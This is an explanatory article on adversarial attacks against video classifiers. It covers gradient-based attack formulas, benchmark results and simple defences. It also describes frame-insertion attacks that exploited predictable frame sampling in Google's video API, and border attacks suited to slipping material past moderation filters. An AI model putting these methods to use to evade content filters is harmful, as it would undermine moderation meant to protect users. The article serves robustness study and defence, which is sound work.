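# Why accurate video classifiers can still be fooled by inputs chosen to fool them

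## How a video classifier reaches a label, and what an attack on it is

A video classifier is a program that takes a video and returns a label from a fixed list, usually the name of an action such as "high jump" or "playing the violin". People use classifiers for content moderation, sports analysis and recommendation. Nearly all current ones are deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training fits these weights to labelled examples. The better classifiers label most ordinary clips correctly.

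An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it while a person would still give it the original label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes a viewer can hardly see could make a network label a set of assorted photographs "ostrich". Video classifiers have the same weakness, and an attacker has more options with video because he can alter every frame slightly or alter only one or two.

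### From file to label

Decoding a ten-second compressed clip at 25 frames per second produces 250 frames. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has three brightness values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255. Most classifiers process only a few of these frames, and the rule for picking them is called frame sampling. *TEA* (2020), an action-recognition network, takes 8 or 16 frames spread over the clip. In the faster of its two test modes, it resizes each frame to 256 × 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224. With 8 frames, the network therefore receives 8 × 224 × 224 × 3 = 1,204,224 numbers, and the other 242 frames have no influence on the label.

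Sampling rules vary. *SCSampler* (2019) compares four: ten short clips drawn at random, ten equally spaced clips, ten clips that a small auxiliary network scores as informative, and every clip in the video. *Prompting Visual-Language Models for Efficient Video Understanding* (2021) draws 16 frames at random five times and averages the results, so two runs on one video may use different frames. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a public test suite for attacks on video classifiers, uses a fixed rule, so one video always yields the same frames.

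The network turns the sampled frames into one unbounded score per label, called a logit. The softmax function can then convert the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Four network designs are common.

- A 2D network with averaging runs an image classifier on each frame separately and averages the scores, so the order of the frames makes no difference.
- A 3D convolutional network slides small filters across time as well as height and width, which lets a single filter respond to a pattern that spans neighbouring frames.
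- A transformer cuts the frames into patches and computes for each patch a weighted mixture of information from the others, with weights that depend on the content.
- A VideoLLM, a language model that answers questions about a video, converts a sample of frames into vectors and processes them together with the words of the question; its logits rank possible next words, and the label is whatever action its answer names.

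One pass often covers only part of a video or part of each frame, so the system combines several passes, mostly by averaging their outputs. This step is called temporal aggregation. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (2020), the usual test scheme for 2D networks takes 25 frames and ten crops of each, or 250 images, while the usual scheme for 3D networks takes ten clips and three crops of each. Systems also differ in what they average. *Temporal Segment Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (2017) combines the logits, which are the scores before softmax, while *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2018) averages the softmax probabilities. The system then outputs the label with the highest average.

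### Two ways of counting errors

Write x for a video, y for its correct label and f(x) for the label the classifier gives. Let 1(…) equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and let E stand for the average over natural videos. The average risk is then

E[1(f(x) ≠ y)],

the probability of an error on a video that nobody has tampered with. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test videos that the classifier labels correctly, estimates one minus this number.

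Now let δ be an alteration, with one entry for every input value, and let Δ be the set of alterations that the rules allow. The adversarial risk is

E[max over δ in Δ of 1(f(x + δ) ≠ y)].

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes the term inside the average as 1 if any allowed alteration causes a misclassification. The number of such alterations does not affect it. Robust accuracy, the share of test videos still labelled correctly after an attack within a stated budget, estimates one minus the adversarial risk. The attack success rate is calculated only over videos that were labelled correctly before the attack, and is the share of those on which the attack reaches its goal.

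The definition keeps y fixed while the video changes, which makes sense only if the alteration is too small to change what the video shows. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example: the new output must differ from the old output, from the true label of the altered input, or from the true label of the original input. The three definitions are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the alterations are small.

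If "no change" is among the allowed alterations, adversarial risk can never be lower than average risk, but it can be far higher. Suppose a classifier labels every natural video correctly, but one in a trillion of the allowed alterations to each video causes a wrong label. The average risk is zero, but the adversarial risk is one because every video has at least one alteration that causes an error. A tester who tries a million random alterations on each of a thousand videos has a 99.9% chance of finding no errors in those billion trials. At a thousand trials per second, the tester would need about 32 years to expect a single error.

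A directed search can succeed much sooner than a random one, as a deliberately simple model shows. In the model, an attacker moves each of the 1,204,224 input values up or down by a fixed amount, and each move raises or lowers the right label's lead over its nearest rival by the same small quantity, g. Random moves mostly cancel, so their net effect is typically about 1,097 g (the square root of 1,204,224, times g). A lead of 7,720 g, about seven times as large, survives all but roughly one in a trillion random patterns. An attacker who knows which direction lowers the lead for each value can reduce it by 1,204,224 g, about 156 times what is needed. Real networks do not add up their inputs this simply, but directed changes are also more effective than random ones in measurements.

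Szegedy and colleagues tested two small networks for handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, caused no errors. Alterations computed against each network caused errors on every image, at average sizes of only 0.058 and 0.065. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues tested a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal proofs had already shown that some inputs violated 172 of its specified properties. Ten billion random samples per property found no violations for 8 of them. A guided method, which repeatedly keeps the samples closest to a violation and explores around those, found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for random sampling. A video classifier has a million or more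 inputs, which leaves much more room for rare errors to go unnoticed.

A real network can also have low average risk and near-total adversarial risk. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports an image classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

Which of the two risks matters depends on who picks the input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that adversarial risk depends only on the single worst alteration. If the disturbance is camera noise, a network that withstands 95% of random alterations overall may be preferable to one that withstands every attack on 80% of inputs but often fails under plain noise on the rest. This is a fair objection to using adversarial risk everywhere, but it does not apply when someone gains from the error and can search for an input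 that causes it.

### How the search works

The standard search turns the machinery of training around. Training relies on a loss J(x, y), here the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to label y, so that J is small when the network gives y with confidence. The gradient of J with respect to the input is a list with one entry per input value, and each entry states how fast the loss rises as that value rises. A single backward pass through the network yields the whole list. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, built an iterated attack from it, which starts at the original input and repeats three steps:

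1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current, partly altered input.
2. Move every input value by a small step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
3. Clip the result: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from its original, or outside the range 0 to 255, back to the nearest permitted value.

As a formula, with x₀ = x:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y))}

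The rule uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the limit ε applies to each value separately. If the loss were a linear function of the input, the most damaging change would move every value by the full ε in the direction of the sign. The loss is not linear, so the attack takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by one brightness level per step and based the number of steps on ε, which gives ten steps for ε = 8. They worked on images, but the rule also applies to video if x stands for the whole stack of frames.

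This version is untargeted: it drives down the probability of the correct label and accepts any wrong one. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label t, and therefore lowers the loss for t:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, t))}

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters when the list of labels is long. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore targeted the label that the network rated least likely, which can change a dog's label to "airplane". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that, on images, forcing a chosen label requires only a modestly larger alteration than an untargeted attack.

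A search by small uphill steps could get stuck at a poor result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on handwritten digits and small photographs by restarting the search from 100,000 random points in the allowed region around an image. The searches ended at different points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They concede that isolated alterations with higher losses may exist that gradient steps do not reach.

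### What the attacker may change, and what he knows

A claim about robustness needs a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may change. The perturbation budget limits the change. The most common budget allows changes to every pixel, but no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. VCR-Bench sets ε at 8 of 255 brightness levels across the video classifiers it tests. A few-frame budget instead limits how many frames the attacker may change, for instance to one per clip, and may allow large changes within those frames. The two limits can also apply together.

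Kurakin and colleagues draw a similar contrast for still images, between their attack, which changes all pixels slightly, and an earlier attack on face recognition, which changed only the pixels of a pair of spectacle frames but changed them a lot. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives a theory for the second kind, with the budget measured by the number of input values that differ. Results under one kind of budget do not convert into results under the other. In the ten-second clip above, a single frame lasts a twenty-fifth of a second and makes up 0.4% of the file, but it makes up an eighth of the network's input if the sampling rule picks it.

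The threat model must also state where the alteration enters the system. An attacker who uploads a file or stands in front of a camera has to account for sampling and resizing, which an attacker who can write directly into the network's input can ignore. This makes the attack harder, but it can still succeed. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier.

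A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can't, but he can estimate the gradient if he can submit inputs and read the scores. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) did this in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They changed all the pixels at once, raising some and lowering others at random, then applied the opposite changes to the original input and took the difference between the two scores. An average over many such patterns approximates the gradient. This takes more queries, so VCR-Bench allows 200 steps for black-box attacks and 20 for white-box ones. An attacker without useful access to the scores can build the alteration on his own network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against the target network.

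Any of these attacks may miss an alteration that works, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure and can be far above it. Uesato and colleagues re-tested a defence for image classifiers that had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation, and a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Readers therefore can't tell from a low attack success rate alone whether the classifier is strong or the attack is weak.

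### What ordinary training asks for

Ordinary training picks the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N labelled examples:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ J(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The sum contains the loss at the natural inputs xᵢ and nowhere else. Two networks that agree on every training video receive the same score, even if one of them keeps its answers throughout the neighbourhood of each video and the other changes them a hair's breadth away. Average risk on new videos is at least what the sum tries to estimate. Adversarial risk depends on the values of f at x + δ, which do not appear in it. (Adversarial training puts them there, by replacing each loss with its maximum over the allowed δ.)

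Practitioners commonly add randomly cropped, flipped or rescaled copies of the training examples, which extends the sum somewhat beyond the original inputs. But this is still random testing, done during training, and like the tester who makes a billion trials, it can miss inputs chosen to fool the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues called such copies statistically inefficient because they resemble one another and come from the same distribution throughout training. Robey and colleagues write that training on random alterations does not make classifiers robust enough to small perturbations.

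The training objective does not determine how a network labels the videos close to each training video, so an ordinarily trained network could still label them sensibly. Many researchers assumed that it would, because a tiny change to a picture does not normally change its subject. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that this assumption failed for every network they studied. They suggested that the errors lie in "pockets" that have very low probability but are close to virtually every test case, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes the comparison exact with a classifier that errs only on rational numbers. This classifier is perfect on real numbers drawn at random, but it has an error arbitrarily close to each of them. The paper also argues that the analogy does not explain why training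 would produce such a pattern of errors.

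## How far accuracy and robustness come apart in video classifiers

Ordinary training doesn't determine how a network behaves on inputs close to each video, so the gap between clean and robust accuracy has to be measured. For years, video researchers had no common benchmark for this. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) tested natural damage, such as packets lost from a video stream. Researchers who studied deliberate attacks used their own code, sampling rules and attack budgets, which made their results hard to compare. VCR-Bench now evaluates 30 classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences under one protocol.

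### Nineteen classifiers under the same attacks

Plinskiy and colleagues picked 100 test videos at random from Kinetics-400, a large collection of clips that each show one of 400 human actions. Their white-box attacks kept to the benchmark's usual limits of 8 brightness levels and 20 steps. The attacks were targeted and adaptive, meaning that the attacker takes any defence into account when he computes the alteration. The published results cover 19 classifiers, with each figure averaged over the attacks. Eight of the 19 show the range:

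| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 27.0 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1 | 66.0 | 28.6 |
| TAdaFormer | 80.0 | 49.5 | 40.4 |
| TSN | 67.8 | 58.4 | 28.2 |
| TSM | 63.1 | 54.9 | 28.5 |
| TSM with non-local blocks | 62.6 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| TANet | 60.6 | 67.0 | 20.0 |
| R(2+1)D | 47.0 | 76.9 | 10.8 |

UniFormerV2, a transformer, has the highest clean accuracy of all 19, but the attacks succeed on more than two-thirds of the videos it had labelled correctly. TSM is an older 2D network that passes some features of each frame to the neighbouring frames. Its clean accuracy is almost 24 points lower than UniFormerV2's, but the two have about the same accuracy under attack. The 1.5-point difference is within the sampling error, which is over 4 points on 100 videos. Low accuracy does not protect a classifier either.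 R(2+1)D, a 3D network that filters space and time separately, comes last on all three measures.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. Between clean accuracy and attack success it is +0.02 (calculated here from the 19 published rows), so among these classifiers, accuracy barely predicts how often an attack will succeed. Nineteen classifiers are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction, and removing just one, R(2+1)D, raises the correlation to +0.20.

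Clean accuracy does correlate with robust accuracy, at +0.49 by the same arithmetic, because robust accuracy in every row equals clean accuracy times the share of attacks that fail. For UniFormerV2, 86.7% × 0.311 gives 27.0%. A more accurate classifier starts with more correct labels, so it tends to have more left after the attack even if it loses the same proportion of them. The equation also implies that the benchmark counts an attack as successful whenever it removes the correct label, even if it doesn't produce the intended wrong one.

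### What the averages hide

These averages mix strong attacks with weak ones, which makes the classifiers look more robust than they are. The benchmark's other main table breaks the results down by attack and pools the classifiers. Without a defence, robust accuracy is 5.2% under I-FGSM, the iterated gradient attack described earlier, and 67.0% under ST-Adv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. The average over the table's seven attacks is 23.7%, but two weak attacks account for four-fifths of that, and the average over the other five is 6.8%.

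The weakness of those two attacks is poor evidence of how robust the classifiers are. One of them, Zhang-DISTS, has another version, Zhang-LPIPS, that uses a different formula for how different two images look to a person. Zhang-DISTS leaves 65.0% of the videos correctly labelled, while Zhang-LPIPS leaves 3.8%. The strongest attack is the better guide to adversarial risk, since an attacker who could try all seven on every video would leave at most 3.8% correctly labelled.

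Attacks on TAdaFormer, the apparent exception, took an average of 18.9 of the 20 permitted steps, compared with 12.5 for UniFormerV2, and made larger changes to the videos. Plinskiy and colleagues infer that only more noticeable changes can fool TAdaFormer. But the attacks may also have run out of steps, and they warn that a model can get a good robustness score because an attack had not finished. Running the attacks for several hundred steps would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

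### Simple defences

Plinskiy and colleagues also tested six low-compute defences that transform the video before the classifier receives it. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, pooled over the classifiers.

| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | AMI-FGSM | Korhonen | ST-Adv | Zhang-DISTS | Zhang-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 67.0 | 65.0 | 3.8 |
| Crop and resize | 9.2 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 56.0 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
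| Rotate | 14.0 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 58.0 | 63.5 | 64.2 | 8.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 34.7 | 61.8 | 61.1 | 4.4 |
| Shuffle frames | 5.3 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 24.9 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 3.6 |
| Flip | 5.5 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 66.6 | 63.5 | 4.1 |
| Temporal median | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 61.8 | 60.5 | 2.9 |

MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM, so each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps. AMI-FGSM is a further variant. The Korhonen and Zhang attacks come from research on how to fool programs that grade image quality.

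Rotation is the most effective defence against the three gradient attacks, but the classifier still labels fewer than one video in four correctly under them. The published figures imply that rotation also lowers clean accuracy from about 74% to 69%, while cropping barely lowers it. Against the Korhonen attack, the two defences raise robust accuracy from 9.2% to 56.0% and 58.0%, but they help little against Zhang-LPIPS. They probably help because they move the altered pixels relative to the grid on which the attacker computed them.

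The two temporal defences do worse. Shuffling the frames helps noticeably only against the Korhonen attack. The temporal median, which replaces each pixel's value with the middle of its values in neighbouring frames, lowers robust accuracy in all seven columns. It can remove a disturbance that lasts only one frame, but these attacks may alter every frame.

Even the successes may be overstated. Plinskiy and colleagues used adaptive attacks where they could compute or approximate a gradient through the defence and non-adaptive attacks elsewhere, but their table does not mark which results came from which kind. A non-adaptive attack is built against the undefended classifier, and the defence is added only when the attack is tested. *VideoPure* (2025), which proposes its own clean-up method, reports that the performance of earlier clean-up defences for video drops dramatically against strong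 adaptive attacks. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes research on video defences as still limited. All ten defences in VCR-Bench process the input and leave the network's weights unchanged, so the benchmark does not test adversarial training.

### Does the handling of time explain the differences?

Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that robustness depends more on how a network combines evidence across frames than on whether it is convolutional or a transformer. They point to TAdaFormer, which adapts its filters from frame to frame, and to the relatively low success of attacks on TSM, TSN and TPN, three older networks that combine frames in simpler ways.

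This is a conjecture, because the benchmark compares finished models that also differ in pretraining, size and preprocessing. The two TSM rows come closest to a controlled comparison. Non-local blocks let distant parts of a clip influence one another directly, and the version of TSM that has them is 9 points more vulnerable at nearly the same clean accuracy. This fits the conjecture, but TANet fits it less well. TANet is also built around a module that adapts to the clip's changes over time, yet attacks on it succeed 67.0% of the time. In master's thesis work on fake-video detectors, Musso (2026) found that extensive temporal aggregation strengthened robustness. This gives the conjecture a little outside support, but detecting fakes is a different task.

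All of the benchmark results above also come from 100 videos from one dataset, attacked with one perturbation budget. Plinskiy and colleagues expect that larger budgets or longer attacks could change the ranking, and they do not claim that the results prove any classifier secure. These limits weaken the ranking much more than I-FGSM's 93.0% success rate, because a stronger attack could only raise that rate.

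### Earlier attacks on whole clips

The benchmark shows that newer networks have the same weakness researchers had been demonstrating since 2018. The older experiments are still useful because they restricted the attacker in different ways, and the attacks usually succeeded anyway.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who tampers with a live stream and has no time to compute a new alteration for each clip. Such an attacker needs a universal perturbation, a single pattern computed in advance that works on unseen videos. They attacked C3D, a 3D network with 96.1% accuracy on unaltered clips from UCF-101, a collection of videos of 101 actions. They trained a second network to generate a pattern that changed pixel values by at most 10 brightness levels. To make the attack harder to notice, they designed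 the pattern to make C3D misclassify one action, "applying lipstick", without affecting how it classified the others.

C3D labels 16 frames at a time, and the attacker doesn't know where each group of 16 begins. A pattern fitted to one starting point hid the action in 84.5% of clips when it was aligned, but in only 68.3% on average over all offsets. Li and colleagues then trained the pattern to work from any starting frame, which raised the average to 84%. C3D still labelled 87.5% of the other clips correctly.

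The researchers next tried adding one fixed image to every frame. On UCF-101 this worked about as well, with both rates between 83% and 88%. It worked less well on a collection of hand gestures, where the order of events matters more. For "shaking hand", which no other gesture in the collection resembles, the fixed image succeeded 71% of the time and the changing pattern 79%. They conjecture that C3D relies mainly on appearance to recognise the actions in UCF-101. If so, an attacker has little need to disturb the motion.

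*Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that leaves the picture unchanged and puts a thin coloured border around it, the same one on every frame of every video. On 112 × 112 pixel clips from UCF-101, the accuracy of a 3D network fell from 85.95% to 65.77% with a border one pixel wide, 22.12% with two pixels and 2.05% with four. With a four-pixel border of random colours, accuracy was still 79.74%, and with a black one it was 84.59%, so the drop came almost entirely from the choice of colours. Viewers can see the border, but it hides none of the video, so the attack would suit someone trying to get forbidden material past a filter.

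Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, added one uniform colour shift to each frame, as if the lighting had changed. For I3D, a 3D network that takes 90 frames, the attacker chooses only 270 numbers (three per frame), although the input contains about 13.5 million. When they fitted a separate flicker to each video, it fooled the network on every video they tried, with an average shift of only 1% of the brightness range.

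A universal flicker needed much larger shifts, up to 20% of the range, and fooled I3D on 93% of videos. Random flickers within the same limits fooled it on 32% to 48%, so at this strength a good part of the damage comes from the flicker itself and the rest from searching for the right sequence. The attack also worked with a computer-controlled light bulb in a real room, but people could see the universal pattern there. A flicker's visibility depends on more than its size. In one example, a smooth sequence was less noticeable than a jagged one even though its average shift was two and a half times as large.

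Later work concentrated on making attacks more efficient and their changes smaller. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two programs by trial and error, one to choose frames and the other to choose small regions within them. The attack is black-box. It adds ordinary damage, such as blur, noise or dead pixels, in places where it will fool the classifier, then undoes any unnecessary changes. Against four networks, the attack succeeded on 78–100% of videos from HMDB-51, a collection covering 51 actions, and on 81–96% from UCF-101.

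An attack from 2023 had already succeeded 90–100% of the time on the same networks, so the improvement is mostly in using fewer queries and smaller changes. Against the SlowFast network on HMDB-51, the dead-pixel version needed 203 queries on average instead of 2,295, and its changes were half as large. But against C3D on UCF-101, it made larger changes than the 2023 attack and succeeded less often.

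*Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) describes another physical attack, in which printed textures disrupt both action recognition and the prediction of what a person will do next. The textures also worked on videos and camera paths that were not used to design them.

Altering many frames leaves more evidence of an attack. *USAD* (2026) takes 40 frames from an attacked UCF-101 video and 40 clean ones from the same class, and tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. A shift too small to identify in one frame can become clear over 40. However, the test needs clean frames of the same action, and a defender who relies on the classifier to name the action may not know which ones to use.

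## The explanation from frame sampling

Most of the attacks described so far alter every frame slightly. But a classifier usually discards most frames before its network runs, so an attacker who can predict which frames it will keep needs to change only those. In that case the weakness is in the sampling rule, so a better network would not remove it.

On natural video, sampling reduces accuracy only slightly because neighbouring frames look much alike, and the first frame of a second usually shows the same scene as the other 24. The system catches very short events only by chance. At one frame per second, it catches an event that lasts a fifth of a second about one time in five. But an attacker can put his material in exactly the frames that the system samples. The sampling rule relies on sampled frames resembling their neighbours, and these frames no longer do. Accuracy on natural test videos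 doesn't reveal the problem, because nobody arranged those videos around the sampling rule.

### Google's video service in 2017

In early 2017, Google released the Cloud Video Intelligence API, a service that labels uploaded videos. That March, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, inserted a photograph once every two seconds into three of Google's sample videos. The service's original labels for one of these, a film about animals, had included "animal", "wildlife" and "zoo". With a photograph of a car in one frame out of every 50, it returned only labels related to the car, led by "Audi" at 98% confidence. The researchers tried four photographs in each video, and in all twelve cases the top label matched the photograph, with a confidence between 89% and 99%.

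A follow-up study, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017), showed how so few images could have this effect. The researchers had no access to the network, its training data or its list of labels, so they worked only from the outputs. They first submitted the same video several times and got identical labels and confidence scores each time, which implied that the service did not choose its frames at random.

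The researchers then made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same photograph of a building, and replaced one frame in each second with a photograph of a car. All the labels were about the car when they replaced the first frame of each second, and about the building when they replaced any later frame. They concluded that the labels depended only on the first frame of each second. The result held for videos of different content, length, frame rate, quality and compression format. At 25 frames per second, 1,440 of the 1,500 frames in a one-minute video had no influence on the labels.

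The service also divides the video into shots, which are continuous stretches from one camera. With the car in the second frame of every second, it reported 60 shots, one for each second, but labelled all of them as showing a building. The shot detector had therefore registered frames that did not affect the labels.

Once the researchers knew the sampling rule, they put their photographs in the first frame of every second of Google's sample videos. The top label matched the inserted photograph every time, with 95% to 99% confidence. Poovendran said in a University of Washington article that designers generally build machine learning systems to perform best in benign settings.

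At 25 frames per second, an inserted photograph is on screen for 40 milliseconds. Hosseini and colleagues cite research that people need about 50 milliseconds to comprehend an image, but they report no test with viewers, and some people might notice a flash every second. The original label is still correct as long as those people would say that the film is about animals.

### Misreading frames and reading unrepresentative ones

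Write s for the sampling rule and h for the network, so that the classifier as a whole is f(x) = h(s(x)). An altered video x′, whose correct label is still y, can then get a wrong label in two ways:

- **The network misreads the frames.** A person who saw only the sampled frames s(x′) would answer y, but the network gives a different label.
- **The frames misrepresent the video.** A person who saw only s(x′) would agree with the network, but a person who watched all of x′ would answer y.

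The inserted photographs misrepresent the video. The labelling network received sixty pictures of an Audi, and "Audi" is the right label for them. A more accurate network, or one perfectly robust to small perturbations, would output the same label. Conversely, a better sampling rule does not help a network that misclassifies the frames it receives.

A footnote in the follow-up study gives some support for treating the two as separate problems. Hosseini and colleagues also submitted videos made up of small-noise adversarial examples, and the service withstood them. The evidence is thin because the footnote leaves out how they made the examples and how many they tried. The attack may also have been weak, since they had no access to the network's gradients and, as they note elsewhere, video compression is likely to filter out such noise.

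Two other results in the same study suggest that the network could also misclassify frames. The researchers blended the car photograph into the first frame of each second at 25% strength, a change they describe as hardly noticeable, yet the service returned only labels related to the inserted image. They also set 5% of the pixel values in those frames to 0 or 255 at random, and the labels became entirely irrelevant to the video. A person could easily have recognised the original scene in either case. The 2017 service therefore seems to have had both weaknesses, and its fixed sampling made the misclassifications easier to cause because the attacker had to alter only one frame in 25.

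Sampling does not fully explain the March result either. With a photograph inserted every two seconds, half of the sampled frames contained the photograph and half showed animals. If the service had averaged the probabilities from each frame, "Audi" should have scored around 50%, and some animal labels should have remained. Instead, "Audi" scored 98%, the same as in April with twice as many photographs. "Laptop" did drop, but only from 98% to 91%. At lower insertion rates, some videos received labels for both the photograph and the original content. The researchers don't explain why half of the frames were enough to determine all the labels. It must depend on how the system weights each sampled frame when combining them.

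### Would random sampling help?

Hosseini and colleagues propose that the system keep the same sampling rate but pick its frames at random. Suppose that a video has r frames per second, that the attacker replaces K of them in every second, and that the system draws one frame at random from each of n seconds. Each draw picks an altered frame with probability K/r, so the chance of picking at least one is

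1 − (1 − K/r)ⁿ

If one of the 25 frames in each second is altered, then on average 4% of the sampled frames will be altered. Over a one-minute video this is 2.4 frames out of 60, compared with all 60 under the fixed rule. Random sampling therefore limits how many altered frames the system draws, though it usually lets some through. The chance of drawing at least one is still about 91%, but the chance of drawing six or more is about 3%. The chance of drawing 30, or half the sample, which was the share that was enough in March, is less than one in 10²⁵.

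Under the fixed sampling rule, an attacker could control everything the network received by replacing 4% of the video. Random sampling reduces the attacker's share of the input to their share of the video, so filling half of the input would require replacing about half of the video, which viewers would notice.

Drawing more frames does not reduce this share. If the system draws five frames from each second instead of one, the chance of drawing an altered frame from a given second rises from 4% to 20%, but altered frames still make up 4% of the frames drawn on average.

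The researchers could not change Google's sampling rule, so they randomized the positions of the inserted images instead, replacing two randomly chosen frames in every second of video. A fixed rule picks up randomly placed images as often as a random rule picks up images in fixed places. The service returned mostly the same labels as for the original video, and none of the labels related to the inserted image. By the formula above, a one-minute video would have given the labeller about five altered frames on average, with a 99% chance of at least one, so the service could evidently tolerate a few altered frames among many.

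This is encouraging, but the study does not report how many videos were tested, and a classifier that takes only 8 frames may be less tolerant than one that takes 60. If such a classifier samples 8 frames at random from a 250-frame clip, a single altered frame has only a 3.2% chance of being selected, but it makes up one-eighth of the input if it is. If the system samples new frames each time, an attacker who can resubmit the clip gets another chance with each submission, and ordinary users may get different labels for the same video on different days.

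The draw must also be unpredictable. In VCR-Bench, Plinskiy and colleagues always start the random-number generator from the same number, or seed, 42. This makes sense in a benchmark, because other researchers need to be able to repeat the runs. But in a deployed system, an attacker who knew the seed and the rule could work out in advance which frames would be drawn.

Random sampling also spaces frames unevenly. If a system picks one random frame from each second of video at 25 frames per second, consecutive samples can be anywhere from 1 to 49 frames apart, so it may miss brief events that regular sampling would have caught. *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities* (2020) starts from the Google case and proposes a sampling rule that is provably robust to such insertions and limits the unevenness.

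None of this helps much when the attacker alters the whole clip, because every frame the system could sample is then altered. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses randomness differently, rebuilding the video from short runs of frames copied from nearby positions. It relies on the finding that action-recognition networks tolerate changes in time. In one example, the tenth frame of the new video comes from somewhere between the sixth and fourteenth frames of the old one. Shuffling can disrupt an alteration that depends on the exact frame order, but the frames themselves remain altered, which may be why it did so little against the gradient attacks in VCR-Bench.

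An attacker can also prepare for uncertain timing, as Li and colleagues did, or make the same alteration to every frame, as Żołna and colleagues did with a border. Predictable sampling therefore helps to explain attacks that concentrate on a few frames, but not the high success rates of whole-clip attacks.

### How current systems choose frames

Nine years after the Washington study, the large providers still describe regular sampling as their usual method. Google Cloud's *Analyze videos for labels*, the current documentation for the same service, specifies "one frame per second sampling" for frame-level labels. It does not specify which frame the service takes from each second or how it combines the results, so it does not show that the 2017 attack would still work.

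Newer services that run on general-purpose AI models follow similar rules. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, which may miss details in fast-moving scenes, but developers can change the rate. Microsoft gives about the same rate for Azure Content Understanding and warns that it may miss brief events. According to AWS's *Multimodal understanding*, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model takes one frame per second from videos of up to 16 minutes and spreads 960 frames over longer ones. An hour-long video would then get one frame every 3.75 seconds, although a table on the same page implies the rate stays at one per second for videos of up to 45 minutes.

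Models sample so few frames mainly because of cost. In its guide to the earlier Nova models, AWS describes one frame per second as a balance between capturing detail and using up tokens, the units in which a language model processes its input. Using more tokens costs more, slows the answers and reduces the maximum length of the video. Above its lowest resolution setting, Gemini uses 258 tokens per frame. A one-minute video therefore takes 15,480 tokens at one frame per second, while all 1,500 frames of the same video at 25 frames per second would take 387,000.

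Systems use few frames to save computation, but that doesn't explain why they space them evenly, since processing the same number of randomly chosen frames would take just as much. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks may be part of the reason. *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (2025) compared sampling methods for small models that process both images and text. On VideoMME, a general test of video understanding, evenly spaced frames gave the best results for every model. On another test, MVBench, some models did better with adaptive methods, which adjust the choice of frames to the video. A developer who looked only at VideoMME would have little reason to give up even spacing. However, the study compared even spacing with adaptive methods, so it doesn't show whether random sampling would reduce accuracy.

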